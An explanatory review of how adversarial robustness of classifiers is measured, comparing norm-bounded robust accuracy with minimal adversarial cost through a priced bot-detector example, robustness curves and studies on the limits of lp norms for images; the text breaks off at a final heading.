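# Minimal adversarial cost and norm-bounded robustness for tabular, count and categorical data

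## What do norm-bounded robustness and minimal adversarial cost each report?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep doing so correctly when somebody alters the inputs on purpose. Researchers measure this in two main ways. Norm-bounded robustness is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when each input may move by at most a fixed distance. Minimal adversarial cost is the smallest amount of change, effort or money that an attacker needs to alter the decision on one input. Norm-bounded robustness dominates the research, which deals largely with images and text. But many of the classifiers that people have a financial reason to fool, such as fraud detectors and risk scores, work on tables of mixed data, as *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and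 Troncoso, 2023) points out.

### Classifiers, features and evasion

Many detectors compute a score f(x) from the input x and compare it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the detector flags the input, for example as a bot account or a fraudulent payment. Otherwise, the input passes. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) use this scheme in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* because it covers several families of model, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) to neural networks.

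A hypothetical detector flags a social-media account as automated when its score is above 0. The score starts at 3 and falls by 0.5 for every reply the account has written. It also falls by 0 if the account posts through automation software, 1 if it posts through a web browser, or 2 if it posts through a mobile phone. An account with no replies that posts through automation software scores 3, so the detector flags it.

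The owner of that account can write some replies, or change how it posts, until the score drops to 0. This is evasion, in which an attacker changes an input to an already trained classifier to get the decision they want. The altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes evasion as an attack on samples at deployment time and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

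The detector uses two facts, or features, of different kinds: the number of replies and the posting method. The number of replies is a count, so it can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The posting method is categorical, which means its values come from a list with no order. Other features are numeric or ordinal. A numeric feature, such as the average number of likes per tweet, can also take fractional values. An ordinal feature, such as a customer rating of poor, fair or good, has ranked values with unknown spacing between them.

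Classifiers do arithmetic, so engineers have to turn categories into numbers, usually with one-hot encoding. This writes a category as a row of 0s with a single 1 in the position of its value, so automation becomes (1, 0, 0), browser (0, 1, 0) and mobile (0, 0, 1). With the reply count in front, the starting account is (0, 1, 0, 0). Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that an attack on such data must keep exactly one 1 in the encoded category, so two 1s, no 1s or a value such as 0.4 would make it invalid. They add that switching category always changes two positions, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

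The feasible set contains the inputs that an attacker can produce from a given starting input. For the bot account, it contains every combination of a whole number of replies and exactly one posting method. A feasible change need not be small or hard to notice, and the altered input need not look like the original to a human judge, a condition that researchers often impose on images. Kireev and colleagues deliberately omit that condition for tables because they consider an attack a threat if the attacker can make the input, can afford it and gets the wanted decision.

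### Measuring the size of a change

An lp norm turns a change in several entries into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a vector of changes v with entries v1 to vn:

‖v‖p = (|v1|^p + … + |vn|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and setting p to 2 gives ordinary straight-line length. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the size of the largest change, which is the l-infinity norm. The l0 norm counts the entries that changed, regardless of how much, and is defined by convention rather than by the formula.

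Suppose the bot's owner switches to a browser and writes four replies. The account moves from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 1, 0), a change of (4, −1, 1, 0). This change has an l0 size of 3, an l1 size of 6, an l2 size of √18 (about 4.2) and an l-infinity size of 4. An lp ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen lp distance of a starting point, although only the l2 ball is round.

For images, the l0 norm is the number of altered pixels. An l-infinity limit lets every pixel change, but none by more than the limit. The l2 norm can stay small while many pixels change slightly. Carlini and Wagner adopted these norms as reasonable approximations of human visual perception, but noted that none is perfect.

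### Two optimisation problems

The norm-bounded problem takes a budget, ε, and looks for the worst that can happen within it:

maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, x' is the altered input and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from y. An evaluator ultimately wants to know whether any x' within the budget is misclassified. The loss serves as a proxy because it changes gradually, so a search algorithm can follow its slope upward.

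In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated the problem in a way that much later work follows. They start from a set of allowed perturbations, which the evaluator chooses, and for images they use the l-infinity ball. If the largest loss over the set is small, no allowed perturbation fools the network. This guarantee covers every attack that stays inside the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst allowed perturbation. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These percentages are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attacks may not find the worst perturbation.

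The minimal-cost problem turns this around. The wrong decision becomes the condition, and the price becomes the thing to minimise:

minimise c(x, x') subject to x' being feasible and getting the wanted decision

The cost function c(x, x') measures the attacker's cost of changing x into x'. The minimal adversarial cost, c*, is the lowest cost of any feasible change that works, and is infinite if there is no such change. The term goes back to *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek's (2005) study of spam filters.

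Both problems arise because an attacker wants a confident error and a small change, and usually has to trade one against the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs on images, sorts the programs by how they handle this trade-off. Fixed-budget attacks limit the size of the change and maximize the error within that limit. Minimum-norm attacks find the smallest change they can that still causes an error.

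As that sorting shows, an evaluator can search for a minimum while still using an lp norm. A norm is one possible cost function. If c(x, x') = ‖x' − x‖p, the lowest-cost evasion is the nearest one. Norm-bounded robustness and minimal adversarial cost therefore differ in two separate respects. The evaluator may test a single budget or find the minimum cost of evasion for each input, and may measure a change by geometric distance or by the attacker's effort. Researchers have worked on all four combinations.

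| | Geometric distance | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed budget | Mądry and colleagues: the largest loss within distance ε | Kireev and colleagues: any evasion that costs at most ε |
| Smallest change that works | Carlini and Wagner: the shortest distance to another label | Kulynych and colleagues: the cheapest chain of feasible changes |

According to Kireev and colleagues, early work on evasion belongs in the bottom right corner, and the field largely replaced costs with distances after researchers found adversarial examples in image classifiers. They bring costs back but keep the fixed budget so that they can reuse training methods developed for norms.

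A list of each input's minimal adversarial cost, c*, gives robust accuracy at any budget, because an input withstands a budget of ε exactly when its c* is greater than ε. As *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) sets out, the same list gives a whole curve of robustness against budget. But knowing that an input withstands one budget is not enough to determine its c*. For example, an account that withstands a budget of $10 may have a c* of $11 or $11,000.

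Moving between the columns is harder, because a cost function can have properties that no norm has. A cost, unlike a distance, can differ by direction, as it does for buying followers and getting rid of them. It can also apply to any kind of feature, even one whose values have no numerical difference, and the evaluator can state it in dollars. Kireev and colleagues require almost nothing of the cost except that it be zero only when nothing changes. In their example, a fraud detector has stopped a $200 payment from an Android phone. The evaluator can determine what switching to an iPhone would cost the fraudster, but not whether the switch is an "imperceptible" change.

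### The bot detector with prices

Now give the owner of the flagged account a price list. A reply costs $2, about what online services charged for ghost-writing one when Kulynych and colleagues looked in 2018. Any switch to a browser costs $3 and any switch to mobile $9. (These prices already rule out a norm, since going from browser to mobile costs three times as much as going back.)

The score has to fall from 3 to 0. Each posting method requires a minimum number of replies to achieve this, and further replies only add cost, so the cheapest evasion must be one of three. Staying with automation takes six replies and costs $12. Switching to a browser costs $3 and lowers the score by 1, and the four replies needed to remove the other 2 points cost $8, for a total of $11. Switching to mobile costs $9 and lowers the score by 2, and the two replies needed to remove the last point cost $4, for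 a total of $13. So c* is $11, achieved by switching to a browser and writing four replies.

The order is different if we count changes instead of dollars, with each reply and each switch as one change. Automation needs six changes, the browser five and mobile three, so mobile now gives the minimum. The lp norms, computed on the encoded rows, also order the same three evasions differently from one another.

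| Evasion | Dollars | Changes | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six replies | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Browser, four replies | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Mobile, two replies | 13 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |

Each of the three evasions is the smallest under at least one measure. The evasion that uses only replies is smallest under the l0 norm, which counts changed entries regardless of the size of the change, because six replies change one entry of the row. The browser evasion costs the least in dollars. The mobile evasion is smallest under the count of changes and the other three norms.

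An evaluator's choice of cost function determines which weakness the evaluation finds, which matters to whoever has to repair the detector. If the operator uses the count of changes, sees mobile as the weak point and stops giving credit for it, the minimum count rises from 3 to 5. That looks like a solid improvement, but the attacker's minimum cost stays at $11 because the cheapest evasion doesn't use mobile. If the operator removes the credit for browsers instead, the minimum cost rises to $12 and the count stays at 3.

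The enumeration above gave both an upper and a lower bound on c*, which usually come from separate methods. Finding the browser evasion shows that c* is at most $11. Showing that nothing cheaper works gives the lower bound, and this took only a few lines because just three candidates were left. Carlini and Wagner describe the same division for neural networks, where an attack demonstrates an upper bound and a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder.

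Kulynych and colleagues did this exercise at full scale, using a logistic regression trained on data about real Twitter accounts, including the numbers of tweets and replies, the age of the account and the apps that posted for it. For the 41 test accounts that the model classified as bots, the minimum number of changes needed to evade detection averaged 2.2. When they priced each tweet or reply at $2 and each like or retweet at $0.025, the minimum cost of evasion averaged $35.7 and ranged from $0.02 to $281.6.

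Those averages are for different attackers and in different units. In the first version the attacker could alter every feature, and one "change" moved a feature into the next of 20 brackets, however many replies that took. In the dollar version the attacker could only buy increases in four features. Under that restriction 30% of the accounts had no evasion, so their c* is infinite and the $35.7 average covers only the rest. A report should give the share of inputs with no feasible evasion alongside the average, because the average alone makes the detector look easier to evade than it is.

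### Cost as harm

A related line of research instead uses "cost" to mean the potential harm of a misclassification to the model's deployer. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, note that some errors matter more than others; for example, classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. They record the potential harm in a matrix with one entry for each pair of true class and mistaken class. An input counts as robust if no change within the budget can push it into a class whose entry is above zero, so errors with a zero entry don't affect the evaluation.

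In this work, costs apply to the classifier's mistakes, and the attacker's changes have no cost. Zhang and Evans use the usual norm-bounded attacker, confined to an l-infinity ball. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) still use "cost" this way in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. They build a matrix that assigns a high cost to classifying a malignant tumour as benign, and they bound the attacker by l2 distance. Kulynych and colleagues, who use "adversarial cost" to mean the attacker's effort, call work on misclassification costs orthogonal to theirs.

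In the bot example, the platform might put the harm of a missed bot at $50 and that of a blocked human at $5. Doubling both amounts would leave c* at $11, because the bot's owner pays only for replies and switches. From here on, unqualified "cost" means what the attacker pays.

The attacker's gain is a third quantity, which a harm matrix does not capture. The matrix has a single entry for "fraud passed as legitimate", but a $2,000 payment is worth ten times as much to the fraudster as a $200 one. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of a successful attack as its gain minus its cost. If an unflagged bot account earns its owner $10, an evasion that costs $11 gets past the detector but has a utility of -$1.

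## What does accuracy at a single budget leave out?

Robust accuracy follows directly from the minimal adversarial costs, because an input withstands a budget of ε exactly when its c* is greater than ε. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change at all, so its c* is 0 and it counts as a failure at every budget. Over n test inputs, this gives

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with c* > ε) / n

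This holds for dollars or hours as well as for l2 distance, as long as both measures use the same cost function and feasible set. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines "adversarial frequency" as the share of inputs whose nearest adversarial example lies within ε in l-infinity distance, which is nearly the complement of accuracy at budget ε.

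Robust accuracy at a single budget is one point on a curve. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when the budget is 0, drops by 1/n whenever the budget reaches some input's c*, and levels off at the share of inputs that have no feasible evasion. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of "point-wise" measures.

Drawing the curve takes little computation once the minimal costs are known. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the evaluator only has to sort the distances and sweep a threshold along them, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget (or a binary search on each input). They also recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0, because an attack on images that fails even with an unlimited budget must be faulty. That check doesn't work for tabular data,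 where c* can be infinite. For the bot accounts that Kulynych and colleagues priced in dollars, a correct curve levels off at 30%, the share with no feasible evasion.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

Suppose we run two bot detectors, A and B, on the same five bot accounts. Both miss the first account. The minimal costs of evading A are $0, $6, $7, $8 and $9, and the minimal costs of evading B are $0, $2, $3, $20 and infinity.

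| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | 80% |
| $5 | 80% | 40% |
| $7 | 40% | 40% |
| $10 | 0% | 40% |
| $25 | 0% | 20% |

An evaluator who tests at $5 will prefer A, and one who tests at $10 will prefer B. Both choices are valid, because A makes every account moderately expensive to disguise, while B leaves two accounts cheap to disguise and makes two others very expensive or impossible.

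Such curves can cross any number of times. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier has higher robust accuracy than the second at every budget in one set and lower robust accuracy at every budget in the other.

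Risse and colleagues also found crossings in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used l-infinity budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step on the brightness scale of a colour channel. A network trained on attacked images kept 62%, 32% and 8% accuracy at these budgets, while one trained with a method that aims at provable robustness kept 57%, 43% and 27%. The first method was the best of four robust training methods at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use, yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked, from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, gave results for only one budget.

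### How far published rankings move

The curve is harder to draw for a neural network than in the example because the exact minimal costs are unknown. Attacks give only upper bounds on c*, so a weak attack makes the whole curve too high.

Cinà and colleagues dealt with this in AttackBench by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks and keeping, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them found. These minima give the lowest curve available, which serves as a reference. They then score each attack by area:

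optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the reference curve)

R is the area of a rectangle whose height is the model's ordinary accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the reference curve reaches 0. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that finds nothing within that budget scores 0. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the team found five programming errors in existing attack code. Some of the robustness reported in older papers may well come from the software library the evaluator used.

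In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built on this reference to compare defences. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attack programs, which together cover the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. They strengthened the pool by restarting attacks from random points and steering them towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They tested the attacks on 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs), with 1,000 test images for each.

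Running the whole pool of attacks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers assembled combinations that need less. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They chose the combinations using 17 of the defences and tested them on the 13 held-out ones. They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the main public leaderboard runs at a single budget. With 12,000 queries per image, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 defences under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l-infinity.

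The combinations' advantage over AutoAttack shows more in the curve than at the leaderboard's own budget. At that budget, under l-infinity, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, although the average gap was just 0.2 percentage points. The curve comparison is also approximate. AutoAttack doesn't return minimal distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines.

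The evidence on rankings comes from AutoAttack itself, so it doesn't depend on the new combinations. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under l2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under l-infinity. But under l-infinity they found only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the leaderboard's budget, so most of the changes in rank there presumably happen at smaller budgets.

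The Defense Optimality Index ranks defences without choosing a budget. It compares each model with an imaginary defence whose minimal distance on each image is the largest that any model in the pool achieved. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve. The index still depends on the choice of norm. The top CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity scored 87.7%, but under l1 it scored 25.5% and ranked 14th out of 20.

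All of these experiments concern images and norms, so they don't show how often the curves of fraud or bot detectors cross. The same algebra still applies, because any cost function produces a curve of this kind, and the dollar curves of A and B cross just as the l-infinity curves do.

### Summarising the costs

The area under a robustness curve is the mean of the minimal costs, because each of the n inputs adds 1/n to the curve's height until the budget reaches its minimal cost c*, and so contributes c*/n to the area. The Defense Optimality Index is therefore one mean distance divided by another. Scionis and colleagues caution that the area doesn't show whether a defence is strong against small changes or large ones, and they advise choosing between models by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

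Means have a worse problem, which Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) traced through a line of research in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The more the copies agree, the larger the l2 distance within which the answer provably stays the same. Researchers used to rank training methods by the average distance over a test set, counting misclassified images as 0.

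Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives every image the same answer can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough noisy copies. Its distance is huge on images of that one class and zero on the rest. They then trained a CIFAR-10 network while neglecting hard images, partly by discarding them. At one noise level, this raised the average from 0.562, for ordinary training with noise, to 0.760, higher than any method they compared it with, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend reporting accuracy at several distances instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had named the mean or median distance as the most useful single number, and Sun and colleagues' result is a good reason to prefer the median.

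In tabular data, some examples have no possible evasion, so their minimal cost c* is infinite, and a single one makes the mean infinite. A common fix is to average over successful attacks only, as Kireev and colleagues do for one of their metrics. That average is misleading on its own. Successful attacks on the accounts that detector B had caught cost $2, $3 and $20, an average of $8.33. If the operator improves B so that the $20 account has no evasion either, the average falls to $2.50, even though no account has become cheaper to disguise.

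Kireev and colleagues also report the attacker's success rate, and the average can be interpreted only alongside that rate. Bastani and colleagues also regard the frequency of adversarial examples as usually more important than the average distance among the successful attacks, which they use to separate networks with similar frequencies.

Another option is to cap every cost at a ceiling and average the capped values, which equals the area under the accuracy curve up to that ceiling. This keeps the mean finite but requires choosing a budget again. Detector A has the higher average with a ceiling of $10, but detector B does with a ceiling of $25.

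| Summary, in dollars | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all five accounts | 6 | infinite |
| Mean over successful attacks on caught accounts | 7.50 | 8.33 |
| Mean with costs capped at 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean with costs capped at 25 | 6 | 10 |
| Median over all five accounts | 7 | 3 |
| Cheapest caught account | 6 | 2 |

Medians and other quantiles can be used even when some costs are infinite, because they depend only on the order of the costs. The median is the budget at which attacks succeed on half the inputs, so it is finite if more than half of them have an evasion. The 5% quantile is the budget at which attacks succeed on 5% of inputs. If the classifier gets more than 5% of inputs wrong without any attack, that quantile is 0 and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. It is better to calculate low quantiles over correctly classified inputs and report ordinary accuracy separately.

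Low quantiles matter most when attackers can choose where to start. A loan applicant has one financial history and faces its c*, but the owner of a thousand bot accounts can disguise whichever are cheapest to disguise and abandon the rest. The $0.02 minimum in the bot experiment therefore matters far more to that owner than the average. The minimum is fragile, though, because it depends on one input and can only fall as the test set grows. A 5% or 10% quantile is steadier, although with only 41 accounts a 5% quantile still depends on about two of them.

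It is safest to report the whole curve, along with ordinary accuracy and the share of inputs that have no evasion. Some parts of the curve deserve more attention than others. A large enough change to an image can change its true class. Risse and colleagues found traffic signs of different classes only 0.07 apart in l-infinity distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, so no classifier could keep them apart at the budget of 0.3 that is common for handwritten digits. Bot accounts have no such limit, because a bot remains a bot however much its owner spends on changing the account.

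### The case for a single budget

Accuracy at a fixed budget is easier to measure than minimal adversarial cost. For each input, the evaluator needs only one evasion of cost ε or less, and can stop as soon as an attack finds it. On the 13 held-out defences, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image at the leaderboard's budgets, with the fewest on models that failed on nearly every image. The combinations that Scionis and colleagues built used up to 12,000. A single percentage is also easy to compare across papers if they use the same budget, norm and attacks.

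Sometimes the application determines the budget. If an undetected bot account earns its owner $10, robust accuracy at $10 is the share of accounts that the owner can't disguise at a profit. The rest of the curve then matters mainly for showing how much the result would change if the $10 estimate were wrong.

A fixed budget is most useful in training, where the trainer looks for the model weights that give the smallest loss under the worst change within ε. A standard method, projected gradient descent, finds a bad change by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss and then moving back to the nearest point inside the region the budget permits. The trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point it found, and repeats. Minimal cost doesn't provide the fixed region this method needs, and finding the minimal cost for every training input would mean solving a separate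 search problem each time the weights change.

Risse and colleagues studied models trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing to resist perturbations up to a single l-infinity budget, ε. They found that the slope of the robustness curve changed at about ε. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training pushes the nearest errors just past ε and little further. Testing only at ε would not reveal the change in slope.

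## Why does an lp ball fit images poorly?

Robust accuracy, whether reported for one budget or as a curve over budgets, counts every changed decision inside the ball as an error. This is fair only if the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball.

Evaluators rely on this assumption because attacks produce images that are in no dataset, and paying people to label each one would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the shortcut of giving every nearby image the label of the original. The evaluator chooses the largest ε for which no image in the ball belongs to another class, so that the test covers many images. A program can then count errors without anyone looking at the images.

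Many researchers take the ball to contain only changes that people wouldn't notice, which Goodfellow calls a common misconception. A thick line across a photo of a cat is easy to notice, but the photo still shows a cat, so ideally an evaluator would test the classifier on that image too. Goodfellow also describes testing within the ball as a "toy game" for basic research, with little bearing on practical security.

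### Harmless changes outside the ball

An image of 8 by 8 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide. With black as 0 and white as 1, every row is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Moving the pattern one pixel to the right turns every row into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A viewer still sees the same stripes, but all 64 pixels have changed by 1. The l2 distance between the two images is √64 = 8, the largest possible for an image of this size.

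Setting every pixel to a mid-grey of 0.5 erases the stripes. The grey image is at an l2 distance of √(64 × 0.25) = 4 from the original, half the distance of the shifted image, so any l2 ball around the original large enough to contain the shifted stripes also contains an image with no stripes. The grey image is also half as far away as the shifted one under the l1 and l-infinity norms, and both are at a distance of 64 under the l0 norm.

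If the stripes are w pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes only one pixel in every w, so the l2 distance falls to 8/√w. But even with stripes four pixels wide, the shifted image is as far from the original as the grey one is.

Slightly rotating and shifting a photograph can also produce a large lp distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small colour photographs that other researchers had altered this way, causing a classifier to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the l-infinity distance from the original was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest l-infinity budget in the comparison by Risse and colleagues was 8/255, or about 0.03.

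A network can therefore do well inside the ball and fail just outside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network on photographs to resist l-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 55.7% against those attacks, but only 4.6% against an attack that slightly bends the image by moving pixels.

### Harmful changes inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure in three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images with one of ten categories. One group saw the original images, another saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. For the l0 study, a team member edited 75 digits by hand. For the other two, a program altered photographs to raise or lower their structural similarity to the originals, a standard measure of how alike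 two images look, while keeping each at a fixed distance from its original.

| Norm and images | Size of change | People's accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each study, changes of about the same size could leave the picture recognisable or make it look like something else. But the budgets for photographs were large. The l-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and the l2 budget is six times the one Laidlaw and colleagues used on the same dataset. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people.

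Sen, Zhu and colleagues asked in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) whether any norm matches what people notice. They surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

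They then ran an experiment with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants strengthened an alteration step by step until they could just see a difference. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks.

The experiment could test all the lp norms at once, because an alteration that changes s colour values by the same amount a has an lp norm of a × s^(1/p). Two alterations with the same s and a therefore have equal norms for every p. If people's perception followed any lp norm, they would start to notice both at the same strength. But the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values scattered across the cat picture at a strength of 62, on a colour scale of 0 to 255, and a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a strength of 37. Unlike an lp norm, people evidently give some pixels more weight than others.

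Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the l3 norm came closest to people's judgements, but it still varied a lot between alterations. This result counts against the stricter reading of the ball, that nobody notices changes inside it. It doesn't show that labels change, since people can notice an alteration and still give the image the same label.

### When the label changes and the decision doesn't

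If an lp ball around an image contains images of another class, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball gets those images wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) calls these images invariance-based adversarial examples and finds that classifiers trained for lp robustness are more vulnerable to them than ordinary classifiers.

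In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images from handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a pattern for altering the original. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of its labels were the same new digit.

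The l0 attack succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, and its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The l-infinity attack succeeded on 21 digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. The program was much less effective than a person. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at a budget of 0.4, 88% of them changed label.

These results undercut an argument for the l-infinity norm. Goodfellow had compared distances between digits in the dataset, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest two digits of different classes were 2.83 apart in l2 distance, while random noise that left a 4 readable moved it by 4.8. So an l2 ball that contains the noisy 4 could also contain a different digit. In l-infinity distance, the noise moved the 4 by 0.3 and the closest two digits were 0.76 apart, so a ball seemed able to contain the noisy 4 without containing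 a different digit. But the nearest image of another class need not be in the dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues found some within 0.3.

Even a proof of robustness doesn't rule out this kind of error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched what people saw 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it relies on the original labels still applying.

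Training for robustness made this worse. On the l0 images that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network's labels matched people's answers 80% of the time, while the rates for five robust networks were between 27% and 58%. Networks trained with larger budgets did even worse.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect distance for images is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify any new image without error by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. Under any other distance, no budget works for some images, because a budget large enough to allow every harmless change also allows some that change the class.

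There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had networks that could withstand large perturbation budgets. For photographs they give examples, such as a picture in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. The replacement has an l2 size of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Even a perfect model of human perception would be of limited use if attackers don't care whether people notice their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) sorts attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted attacker has to return an image that nobody can tell apart from the one they were given. Others only have to preserve the content, avoid looking suspicious or deliver something such as an advertisement, and some can submit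 anything. Well over fifty recent papers had confined the attacker to a small lp ball around a given image, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face the tightest restriction and found no convincing example.

Real attackers usually have easier options than a small lp perturbation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but can change the video a lot because viewers will put up with cropping or a filmed television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

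Gilmer and colleagues tested changes outside the l-infinity ball on a digit network trained by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within that ball. One attack changed the background pixels without limit but left the digit readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on such images.

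Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker who can't succeed with a tiny change is free to try a bigger one. They don't claim that subtlety is worthless, and an attack that is harder to notice may work for longer before somebody blocks it.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that researchers should relax the bound and allow any change that preserves the true label. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it brings back the problem the ball was meant to avoid, which is deciding whether a changed image still has its original label.

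### Learned distances

Another approach is to keep the ball and replace the norm. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs two images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, rescales the network's internal responses at each layer, and takes the l2 distance between the two sets.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on about 2,800 pairs of photographs, made with seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. They showed people the photographs in each pair one after the other and asked whether the two were the same. The share of "different" answers for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with its average LPIPS distance.

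They then trained a network against attacks inside an LPIPS ball and tested it on five kinds of attack it had not been trained on, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The network scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for one trained on l2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on l-infinity attacks. But their strongest attack within the LPIPS ball reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

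LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so attackers can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions. People had unanimously judged one of the two closer to the reference. LPIPS matched their judgment on 92% of the sets, and l2 distance did on 80%. Ghildyal and Liu then used projected gradient descent to alter the closer image, too slightly for people to see, so that each measure would reverse its ranking. This worked on 78% of the sets that LPIPS had ranked correctly, but on only 24% of those that l2 had ranked correctly.

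LPIPS is thus the better measure for ordinary distortions but is easier to attack. The attack increases an image's LPIPS distance from the original without visibly changing the image, so an LPIPS ball can leave out changes nobody would notice. An evaluator who searches only inside that ball would miss them and could overestimate the classifier's robustness.

### What the norms are still good for

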